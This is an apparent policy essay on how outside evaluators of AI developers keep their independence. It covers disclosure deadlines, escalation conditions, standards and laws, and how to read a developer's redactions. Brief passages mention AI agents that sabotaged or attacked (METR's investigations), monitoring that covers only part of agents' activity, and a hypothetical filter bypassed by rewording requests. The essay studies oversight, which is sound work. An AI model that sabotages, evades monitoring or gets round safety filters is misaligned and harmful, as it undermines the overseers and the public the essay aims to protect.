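Labenz could wait because neither he nor OpenAI had to act by a particular date. Security researchers often set a deadline. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the team includes this deadline in every report it sends. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details of the flaw 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes the details when the 90 days end.

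In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline for a fix (Willis, 2025). It keeps the technical details private, so the public can learn that a flaw exists without learning how to exploit it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists the pending reports, and the version updated on 3 November 2026 includes several sent to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January.

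The deadline puts pressure on the maker without the researcher having to judge each time whether Apple is acting in good faith. Apple also has no reason to take publication personally, because the same deadline applies to every maker. But Project Zero can do this because it can obtain the software it studies without the maker's help, so Apple can't prevent it from testing the next version. An evaluator that tests unreleased models depends on the AI developer for access, and the developer can withdraw it.

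A fixed period of 90 days would also not suit many AI findings. An evaluator that tests a model ten days before release needs an answer within days, but a tendency to deceive may take many months of research to remove. For a warning given before release, the deadline could be the release date. If the developer had not answered by then, the evaluator could announce that it had raised a serious concern and received no answer. A model that the developer uses only internally has no release date, so the evaluator would need to agree on a deadline with the developer.

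In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed extending coordinated disclosure to AI flaws, which they define to include unsafe or otherwise undesirable behaviour as well as security holes. In 2026 they turned the idea into a reporting system, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A researcher can fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordinators such as CERT, and public incident databases. This is useful because one method of getting round safeguards may work on many companies' models, and at present whoever discovers it has to tell each company separately.

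FLARE-AI mainly helps a warning reach the right people, and does less when those people ignore it. Longpre and colleagues do not include the lack of a deadline among the five problems they identify with current reporting systems. They also list no way to disclose a report publicly within FLARE-AI, though a researcher can download the report and publish it elsewhere.

### Researchers nobody invited

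Many people who find flaws in AI systems have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms they accepted when they opened an account. They can publish without asking anyone, but they may be breaking those terms. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter about this. According to ReadWrite, they wrote that companies applied their rules against misuse so broadly that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for testing a model's safety.

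The signatories asked for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people for responsible testing, and a direct channel for reporting findings. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that for now, researchers could have an effect only through "gotcha" moments that embarrassed a company in public.

Stanford HAI reported that speakers at an October 2024 workshop repeated the call for legal protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing protections cover people who test software for security holes. Someone who shows that a chatbot discriminates or produces harmful advice may not qualify, because these are not security problems. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, who used to test software security for a living, said his earlier work had clear rules on whom to tell about a flaw and when. In AI, he said, his practice was to write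 a paper and post it online.

Reporting channels have improved more visibly than legal protection. By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had reporting forms for outsiders, but Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Only three of the 12 systems they studied allowed anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. Of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only Anthropic offered anonymity, which matters most to people who fear retaliation.

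If a developer ignores an evaluator's private warning, a researcher who has no contract with the developer may independently find the same flaw once the model is public, and publish it. The evaluator can't tip off such a researcher without breaking its own agreement with the developer. But it has a reason to support legal protection for these researchers, even if it doesn't need that protection itself.

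### The Red Cross's conditions for speaking out

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits detainees and helps civilians in wars, depends on governments and armed groups for access and normally raises abuses with them in confidence. It has long had to decide when to stop relying on private talks, and its *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) explains what it may do if they fail.

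Its confidentiality depends on the authorities taking its recommendations seriously. If they don't, it may discreetly seek help from others it trusts to keep the matter confidential, such as a friendly government. It may then say publicly that it is dissatisfied with the dialogue or with the response to a particular problem, which it mentions only in general terms. It does this partly so that people don't mistake its silence for approval.

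As a last resort, the ICRC may publicly condemn specific violations of the laws of war. It does so only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violations are major, and they are repeated or likely to be repeated.
- Its staff saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened.
- Confidential talks, and any attempt to work through others, have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

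The ICRC used this power on 29 June 2007, when its president, Jakob Kellenberger, denounced the Myanmar government's abuses against civilians and detainees, according to the ICRC's *Myanmar* (2007). The ICRC's annual report says it had tried and failed to restore a meaningful dialogue with the authorities about resuming crucial work. According to an interview published on ReliefWeb later that year, the ICRC was still helping families visit detainees and running a centre for disabled people. Speaking out did not end its work in the country, but the government had already restricted that work severely, so the ICRC had less access to lose.

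### The water pumps again

To see how the conditions might apply to AI, suppose the developer in the earlier invented case releases its model with the new filter. The evaluator tests the public version and finds that rewording a request gets round the filter, so anyone can use the model to break into a common make of water pump. Over six weeks, the evaluator reports this to the safety team, then the senior employee responsible for safety, then the board. Each thanks the evaluator, but the developer doesn't change the filter.

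The first condition probably holds, since an attack could cut off a town's water and anyone can exploit the flaw repeatedly. The second does too, because the evaluator ran the tests itself and can repeat them. The third doesn't hold yet, because the evaluator has tried everyone at the developer but no one else who could reduce the danger. The pump's manufacturer might be able to repair the control system, and a government cybersecurity agency could warn the water companies.

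Publishing the full finding now would also fail the fourth condition, because it would show attackers where to look while the pumps were still vulnerable. The evaluator could instead take the ICRC's intermediate step by announcing that it has raised a serious concern about the released model and considers the response inadequate. If the manufacturer then repairs the pumps and the developer still does nothing about its filter, the case for publishing becomes much stronger. The contract would have to permit both the outside contacts and the public statement if they relied on anything confidential.

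The comparison fails because the ICRC has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions and measures conduct against treaties that governments have accepted. The evaluator has no comparable law to define a "major" failing in an AI filter. It is also warning about an attack that may never happen, whereas the ICRC condemns violations that have already occurred.

The ICRC can promise more secrecy than an evaluator can. Several international courts accept that it may refuse to hand over confidential information, and according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, no other organisation has this privilege. The ICRC warned in a memorandum that parties who expected its information to end up in court would probably stop cooperating with it. A developer has to allow for the chance that a court or legislature will demand an evaluator's records.

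Most importantly, by staying silent the ICRC keeps the access its staff need to bring food, medicine and family news to people who would otherwise go without. It also refuses to act as a commission of inquiry, whereas an evaluator's whole purpose is to inquire. The public benefits from an evaluator's access only if the developer fixes something or the evaluator publishes something, so continued access does the public little good once the developer has stopped responding and publication is blocked. An evaluator should therefore be more willing to speak out than the ICRC is.

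### Whether to announce the conditions in advance

The ICRC published its guidelines so that the authorities it deals with would understand its methods and could largely predict what it would do. If an evaluator did the same, developers would take its private warnings more seriously. A developer that receives a warning today has to guess whether anything will follow. If the evaluator has said it will announce a concern that is still unresolved after 30 days, the developer knows what will happen if it ignores the warning.

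Announced conditions would also help the evaluator overcome its own reluctance to publish. A director who fears losing access can always find a reason to wait another week, but with a published rule, she would have to explain to her staff and the public why she was breaking it. The developer would also be less likely to treat publication as an attack, because it knew the terms when it gave the evaluator access.

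The main danger is that developers will choose evaluators who make no such announcement. They might also share less with an evaluator that has published its conditions, or give it only models that are unlikely to trigger them. No direct evidence shows how large these effects would be. The ICRC's experience is only slightly encouraging, because governments have other reasons to give the organization access.

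If an evaluator publicly promises to speak out when a serious warning goes unanswered, people will take its silence to mean that all is well. They could be wrong, because a contract may prevent the evaluator from keeping its promise. The evaluator would have to secure the right to speak before making the promise, and say which of its projects the promise covers.

If the condition for escalating a warning is as vague as "major risk", an evaluator could always decide it hadn't been met. A precise condition, such as a score on a particular test, would encourage a developer to stay just below it. Conditions about procedure avoid much of this difficulty. An evaluator could state how long it will wait for a reply, whom it will approach next, and what it will then say in public, without trying to define every danger in advance.

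Developers would probably be most willing to accept a rule resembling Project Zero's notices and the ICRC's statements about dialogue. The evaluator would disclose only that it had raised a serious concern, when it did so, and whether the developer had answered. This would reveal no trade secrets and give attackers very little useful information. The developer could still object that the statement would alarm people without letting them judge the concern, so the developer should have the right to publish a reply alongside the statement. If several leading evaluators adopted the same rule, developers would find it harder to avoid by switching evaluators.

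## Which standards and laws protect evaluators' independence?

A developer that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can look for another that doesn't impose them, unless every evaluator insists on the same conditions or a law imposes them on every developer. Several groups have written such conditions since 2025, but the most demanding are proposals that no developer has to follow. The laws in force are weaker, and they deal more with whether a developer brings in outsiders than with how it treats them afterwards.

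### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's pledge to embed evaluators, a group of twelve research organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It covers all the main threats to independence:

- Access: embedded evaluators should see what the developer's own senior risk assessors see, apart from customers' data, and talk to staff one to one.
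- Conflicts of interest: a developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds.
- Control of findings: the evaluator should have full editorial control and be free to say where other evaluators or the company's employees disagree with it.
- Confidentiality: the developer may redact only within a fixed time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
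- Retaliation: the developer should not punish an evaluator for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether by suing it or by cutting its funding.

The letter also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them speak directly to the board, which Nathan Labenz had to arrange for himself in 2022.

The letter doesn't forbid fees. Anthropic could therefore pay Accenture for its evaluation, but the two companies' joint business would disqualify the firm.

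The redaction rule is loose because a developer can describe a great deal as intellectual property. Anthropic could have defended its heavy cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on grounds of intellectual property and public safety. Under the letter, Anthropic would have had a deadline, but nobody would have had the job of deciding whether its cuts were justified.

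The protection from retaliation covers evaluators but not the developer's employees. The letter has no legal force, and its signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their organisations to refusing worse terms.

### The AEF-1 standard

The letter cites AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the same forum, as an example of suitable terms. An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 completes a checklist about the conditions it worked under. Transluce, SecureBio and METR have used it.

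One clause states that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes another, which calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The evaluator must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.

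AEF-1 can't compel developers, but its published benchmark helps readers recognize poor terms. Without that benchmark, few readers would have known that SecureBio's four days with OpenAI's Astra were short.

The checklist is weaker on conflicts of interest. It asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or are hoping to join it. He gives an example of each:

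- A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his recent job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- One member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November study of the company, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

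Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the last example, so METR did not hide the talks. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably already covers all three cases but, unlike a specific question, it leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant.

Medical and scientific publishing has long had rules for handling competing interests. The journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. AEF-1 could adopt both rules by adding a few lines. Because the field is small, many evaluators would have something to declare, but they could keep working.

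The organisations that wrote AEF-1 are among those it is supposed to restrain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared donors, board members and former employers among the forum's members. For example, Guidelight's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are a good reason to have people from outside the field revise AEF-1's section on conflicts of interest, although professions often write their own rules and the ties don't make AEF-1's clauses wrong.

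### Four levels of assurance

AEF-1 describes the minimum conditions for an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) instead proposes a scale for rating how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the first of their four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, it sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. At the fourth, it could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

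A scale like this would have helped readers of METR's Hugging Face investigation, because a newspaper could have reported the level to show how far METR relied on what OpenAI told it.

The levels measure how much an auditor can verify, but an auditor with excellent access can still be too friendly to the developer. Brundage and colleagues add separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait before starting work. Auditors would also set their own criteria instead of only checking the tests the company had chosen. The company could correct factual errors, and its board would receive the full report even if the public saw a redacted one.

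They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's current pilots show why. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company for dictating different terms to each of its four assessors, who got very different amounts of time and access.

The paper is not binding, and some of its many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from an auditing regime. But several of its safeguards, such as waiting periods, would restrict the staff of those same organisations.

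### What the developers propose and promise

The developers' own guidance gives them more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. OpenAI went further in September 2026, according to Reuters. It promised assessors editorial independence and said that methods and conflicts of interest should be public, though it kept the right to protect sensitive information.

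In October 2026, Anthropic published its own test of independence in *An update on independent evaluators*. Evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can pass this test because a firm of its size hardly depends on Anthropic. But the evaluators' letter includes a different criterion, whether the evaluator and developer do other significant business together, and Accenture and Anthropic do.

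President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is the only text discussed here that all these companies have signed.

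It is also the vaguest. According to Reuters, the accord is one page long and sets no rules for the reviews, so a company could fulfil it by giving METR the same access as an employee for years, or by paying a consultancy to read its policies for a week. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but if a signatory suppressed an evaluator's report, the evaluator could only complain publicly, and only if its contract allowed it.

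### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving these conditions legal weight. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine them for violations a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

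The code requires outside evaluation in some circumstances (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). A developer that has signed the code must have independent experts test a model for severe risks unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a search. The evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets. In return, the developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission, a protection that UK AISI had to request for itself.

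On access, the code promises only what is "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest what each term might mean in practice:

| Wording in the code | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal |
| State of the art | See some of the model's internal workings | Substantial |
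| More innovative | See everything and retrain the model | Comprehensive |

The third level would let evaluators look for abilities that a model's training has hidden, but a developer could argue that the first level was enough. Evaluators can also have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after signing the code.

The code protects evaluators from retaliation most clearly when they test models already on the market. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to these models and may not take legal or technical action against them for testing in good faith and publishing what they find. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to what researchers without contracts requested in their 2024 letter. But evaluators who test a model before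 release still work under confidentiality agreements. The code requires developers to pass on outside reports to the Commission only as far as these agreements allow, so a developer with a contractual right of approval can keep a report private.

American law has developed state by state. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The public can learn from these disclosures that an evaluator took part, but not whether it was free to disagree.

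Two other California bills cover those who assess AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and withdraw approval from any that lost its independence from the industry. Developers of certified systems would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek inspection, but also to choose the body that certified most readily. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 and let the public report misconduct by auditors.

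Illinois's SB 315 begins to give outside auditors of AI companies a legal role. A legal duty to have an audit helps independence in one respect, because a developer can't respond to a harsh report by going without an auditor. But it can still hire a more lenient one next time, unless the law also limits how developers choose, pay and dismiss auditors.

The FRONTIER Act, which would give the Department of Commerce the leading role, is still a bill in Congress, so it gives evaluators no rights. A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene after certain dangerous incidents, but it excludes those that happen during structured testing, when an evaluator is most likely to discover a problem.

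Government evaluators have focused on the quality of testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has published guidance on running automated evaluations. This guidance can make results more reliable, but it can't make an evaluator independent of the company that supplied the model.

### A strict evaluator may not be invited back

The table sets the main rules against the five threats to independence.

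| Threat | Strongest proposal | Strongest rule with some legal weight | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of access | The letter: the same access as senior risk assessors | EU code: "appropriate" access | Who decides what is enough |
| Control of publication | The letter: editorial control and narrow, time-limited redaction | EU code: 30 business days, for models already released | Contracts covering unreleased models |
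| Money | The letter: no other significant business and no payment tied to findings | EU code: evaluators must be independent | Donors who own part of a developer |
| Personal ties | Brundage and colleagues: waiting periods in both directions | None specific to friendships | Close friends and future job offers |
| Fear of losing the relationship | The letter: protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | EU code: no retaliation over tests of released models | Whether the developer invites the evaluator back |

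Bak-Coleman identifies future access as a pressure on evaluators that AEF-1 can't address, and the other standards and laws do little better. A developer that sues an evaluator or cancels its contract midway has plainly retaliated, but if it chooses someone else for the next model, no one could prove that the choice was a punishment, since the developer may simply have wanted different expertise.

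Financial regulation gives auditors partial protection. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must publicly report the change within four business days and describe any significant recent disagreements with the departing auditor. The auditor then provides a letter saying whether it accepts the company's account. The company can still change auditors, but investors can read both accounts.

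AI developers could adopt the same practice without waiting for a law. A developer would announce when an evaluator's work ended, and the evaluator would have the right to say whether they still seriously disagreed. This would also discourage companies from silently withdrawing from joint assessments, which METR allowed in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It would work less well for one-off tests, because a developer that never promised a second test would have nothing to announce if none took place.

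### Would mandatory audits become a formality?

Some supporters of outside assessment worry about making it compulsory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

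Suppose a law requires a safety audit every year. Developers want a clean report by the deadline, and auditors compete to supply one at a predictable price. The auditors settle on a standard list of tests, and developers learn to pass them. The models change every few weeks, so the certificate soon describes a system that the company no longer uses, but the company still shows it to a court after an accident.

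Compulsory audits have failed in this way before. American law required Enron to have its accounts audited before it collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie recount that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. The unreliable pollution audits in Gujarat were compulsory too.

But both examples also support the reply to this objection. In Gujarat, changing the auditors' incentives made them report far more honestly. After Enron, Congress kept compulsory audits but changed the rules around them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made them wait a year before taking certain senior jobs there. It also created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect the auditors' work.

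Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a separate body to handle accreditation and funding, because developers now either test their own systems or choose who does. Either body could keep lenient auditors out of the market, which an individual evaluator can't do just by keeping its own standards high.

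These reforms don't guarantee good audits. PCAOB staff estimated that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the typical rate is probably lower. The figure is still high for a profession that has been inspected for two decades, though the public knows it only because of those inspections.

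AI auditors also lack settled methods, whereas accountants broadly agree on what accurate accounts look like. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. A law that fixed a list of tests today could force auditors to keep using bad ones. Brundage and colleagues would reduce this risk by letting auditors choose their methods and by having each finding expire when the facts it relied on change.

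The objection is therefore stronger against some laws than others. A compulsory certificate that a model is "safe" would claim more than the science can support, and would be worse if it also shielded the developer in court. Rules about how developers treat evaluators don't depend on settled science, because they apply whatever tests the evaluator decides to run. A legislature could already limit redactions, forbid other business between developers and their evaluators, and require developers to give evaluators enough time and disclose why an evaluator left.

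## What happens to an evaluator's credibility if it judges a developer's motives?

Contracts, standards and laws can limit what a developer removes from an evaluator's report, but they don't settle how the evaluator should describe a developer that seems to be hiding something. The evaluator can list what the developer removed and explain why that matters, or it can accuse the developer of concealment. An accusation would attract more attention, but readers would have to trust the evaluator on something it hasn't measured.

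### Five statements about one redaction

Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft report that a company's monitoring system reads only 60% of what its AI agents do inside the company. The company removes the figure before publication, saying it could help attackers. The evaluator could make five statements about the removal, and each needs its own evidence.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
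| The company removed a figure about monitoring | The draft and the published report |
| The removal matters | The evaluator's reasoning, to see whether its conclusion looks weaker without the figure |
| The stated reason is inadequate | Expert advice on whether the figure would help an attacker, or a similar figure the company has already published |
| The company benefits | Facts about its interests, such as a coming share sale or a competitor with better monitoring |
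| The company meant to hide a risk | Records or testimony from the people who made the decision |

The evaluator can usually show from its own work that the company removed the figure and that the figure mattered. To show that the stated reason is inadequate, it also has to consider what the company could have published instead. If "somewhat more than half" would have informed readers without helping attackers, security doesn't explain why the company cut the whole passage. METR already makes such judgements, as when it disagreed with two of Anthropic's reasons for redactions in March 2026.

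Showing that a company benefits from a redaction is easy but proves little about its motive, because companies benefit from almost every redaction, including the justified ones. For example, a company avoids a lawsuit by removing customers' data.

A claim that the company meant to hide a risk is about motive, and is much harder to support. Several people may have taken part in the decision. A security engineer may have feared an attack, while a communications manager was glad to see an embarrassing number removed. To learn whose reason prevailed, the evaluator would need their messages or testimony, and legal privilege may prevent it from getting some of that evidence.

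METR's *Frontier Risk Report* analyses the motives of AI agents, not companies. It sorts facts into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). METR's Hugging Face report also examines why the agents attacked, but even with transcripts of their reasoning, METR could not fully check its findings about their aims. Evaluators have no comparable record of an executive's thinking, and they cannot rerun an executive's decision with different instructions, as they can with an agent's.

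### Inferring concealment from a redaction

A redaction is evidence of concealment only if companies that are hiding something redact more often than companies that aren't. Even then, the evidence can be weak. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports concern companies that want to conceal a serious risk, and that 90% of those reports contain a redaction. Suppose that 60% of the other 900 do too, because those companies still have trade secrets and customers' data to protect.

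That makes 90 redacted reports about concealers and 540 about everyone else. The chance that a redacted report concerns a concealer is therefore 90 in 630, or about 14%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(concealment given redaction) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14

The redaction should raise a reader's suspicion only from 10% to 14%. An evaluator that accused every company with a redacted report would be wrong six times out of seven.

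The result depends heavily on how often innocent companies redact. If only 10% of them did, the same redaction would raise the chance of concealment to 50%. Narrow grounds for redaction let more information through, and they also make each remaining redaction more informative, because a company with nothing to hide would rarely need one.

On the original numbers, only about 3% of reports without redactions would be about a company that conceals risks. In practice that figure would be too low, because a company can also hide a risk by never telling the evaluator about it.

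### When the redactions favour the company

A company whose policy is to remove details of its models' design will do so in every report, whether or not it is hiding anything, so its later redactions add little evidence to the first. Repeating the calculation for each of five redacted reports would therefore overstate the chance of concealment, putting it at about 46%.

The direction of the redactions can be stronger evidence. Suppose a company has removed ten passages over several reports, and nine of them would have made it look worse. Suppose also that a redacted passage has an 80% chance of being unfavourable if the company is concealing something and a 50% chance if it is innocent. If each redaction is a separate decision, the pattern is about 27 times as likely if the company is concealing something, which would raise the chance of concealment from 14% to about 82%.

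That figure may be too high, because innocent companies may also remove more bad news than good. A description of a successful attack, for example, is both unflattering and dangerous to publish. If 70% of an innocent company's redactions were unfavourable, finding nine unfavourable redactions out of ten would raise the chance to only about 27%.

A closer comparison, of how the company treated the same figure at different times, would help. If the company published its monitoring figure in the spring, when it was 95%, but removed it in the autumn, when it was 60%, the security argument for removing it should have applied in the spring too. The company could reply that a low figure is more useful to an attacker than a high one, so even this comparison leaves some doubt.

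The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international standards for financial auditors. According to its *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), auditors must consider whether managers' judgements about a company's ability to stay in business together indicate possible bias, even if each judgement is reasonable on its own. The bias may be intentional or unintentional, so an auditor can respond to the pattern before deciding whether anyone meant to mislead.

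An AI evaluator could report redactions in the same way, without alleging intent. It could write that the company removed nine unfavourable passages and one favourable one, had published comparable figures when they were better, and gave a certain explanation when asked. The evaluator could add that it now gives less weight to evidence the company selects.

The count would be credible only if it included every redaction, since ten examples picked from forty would prove very little. The evaluator should also decide in advance what makes a passage unfavourable. A colleague could then sort a mix of removed and kept passages without knowing which ones the company had removed.

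An evaluator's contract would have to allow it to comment on a developer's motives. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR worked with OpenAI to find "mutually agreeable language" for describing redactions. A company might agree to "some details of training removed" but object to a count of the unfavourable details removed, and it would be very unlikely to agree to a sentence about its intentions.

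Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI protects against redactions of merely unfavourable findings, but this protection depends on OpenAI's reason for the request, so Apollo would have to prove a motive to prove a breach. METR's agreement with Anthropic instead limits redactions to narrow categories, so METR can check whether a removed passage fits one of them without knowing the motive for removing it.

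### Reasons to leave motives alone

Besides resting on weak evidence, a public accusation of dishonesty gives the company a reason to end its relationship with the evaluator, and perhaps to sue for defamation.

An accusation can also stop a useful conversation. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure. Nothing in the published record suggests that the first answer was more than a mistake. If METR had called it a lie, Anthropic would probably have passed the question to its lawyers, and the public might never have seen the correction.

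Accusing a developer of bad motives also gives it something to dispute other than the evaluator's findings. If an evaluator reports that a company monitors 60% of its agents' activity, and adds that executives had the figure redacted to hide it, the company can dispute the accusation instead of defending the 60%. It might show, for example, that a security engineer requested the redaction. Readers who see the evaluator lose that argument may also doubt the figure, even though it was correct.

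METR's rules would exclude most remarks about a developer's motives, because METR asks staff who comment on developers to make specific points based on public evidence.

### Reasons not to ignore them

An evaluator can't entirely ignore a developer's motives, because they affect which evidence the evaluator receives. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts of its agents' work, 20 of which show sabotage, and gives an evaluator 100 that show none. If the developer had picked the 100 at random, a clean sample would occur only about 12% of the time, so it would be fair evidence that the sabotage rate was below 2%. If the developer had picked them to look good, a clean sample would be certain, and the evaluator would learn almost nothing from it.

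The evaluator can often avoid this problem by choosing the sample itself, as METR did when it traced randomly chosen messages at OpenAI. That test showed how much was missing, regardless of whether the cause was concealment, carelessness or a difficult search. If an evaluator can't choose its own sample, it can state who chose it and how much that limits the result.

An evaluator can also warn that an arrangement would let a developer conceal information, without claiming that anyone intends to do so. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October argued that the structure of the company's pilots makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, according to thezvi. Readers can compare that argument with the published terms on interviews and redactions without knowing what OpenAI's executives want.

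An evaluator can also lose credibility by saying nothing about motives. If it lists nine one-sided redactions without commenting on the reasons for them, it may look captured by the developer, particularly when critics are already attacking its ties to that developer, as they have METR's. It could reduce that suspicion by stating that it did not investigate why the company made the redactions. Otherwise some readers will assume that it investigated and found nothing wrong.

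An evaluator that refuses to call a company secretive without proof of intent should be just as reluctant to call one sincere. When METR called OpenAI very forthcoming, it was describing conduct, but readers may take the phrase as a judgement of OpenAI's honesty.

An evaluator may occasionally have direct evidence of motive. Suppose an embedded team finds a message from a manager asking colleagues to think of a security reason for removing the 60% figure because it looks bad. The message would strongly support a claim about that manager's motive, but it wouldn't show why the final decision-maker agreed. It would therefore be better for the evaluator to quote the message than to make a claim about the company's motives. The contract might not let it do either in public, but it could take the message to the board.

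### How auditors and accident investigators treat intent

Financial auditors have to consider intent because it separates fraud from error. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) defines fraud as an intentional act that involves deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. The revised standard applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

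Under this standard, the auditor starts by presuming that there are risks of fraud in how a company records its revenue. It must also treat managers' ability to override the company's controls as a fraud risk, however small it judges that risk to be. Neither requirement means the auditor has to believe that a particular manager is dishonest, and the auditor doesn't decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense.

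Earlier wording told auditors to remain sceptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of the managers' honesty. The IAASB removed that passage because mentioning past experience might weaken their scepticism. It wants auditors to approach each audit without relying on earlier impressions. That would also be sensible for an AI evaluator returning to a company whose staff it knows and likes.

Auditors who suspect fraud can act on the suspicion without making a public accusation. The IAASB requires them to question managers at an appropriate level and to judge whether the company's own investigation and remedies are adequate. If they find a misstatement due to fraud, they must reconsider whether they can rely on what managers told them earlier. If they suspect that managers are involved, they must normally inform the board or whoever oversees those managers. In exceptional cases they may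 consider withdrawing from the audit, and the law may require them to notify the authorities.

Several of these duties would suit AI evaluators. Auditors must investigate when people in the company give inconsistent answers, and must make some tests unpredictable so that the company can't prepare for them all. An evaluator could do both without judging anyone's character, but it would need a broader scope than METR had at OpenAI. The agreement on the Hugging Face attack excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, both of which an auditor would have had to assess.

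Auditors also have an advantage over AI evaluators because they measure accounts against established rules, so they can often show that a figure is false before asking why. An AI company that leaves an alarming test result out of a report may not have broken any rule. Without a duty to disclose, evaluators have a harder time distinguishing concealment from an ordinary decision about what to include.

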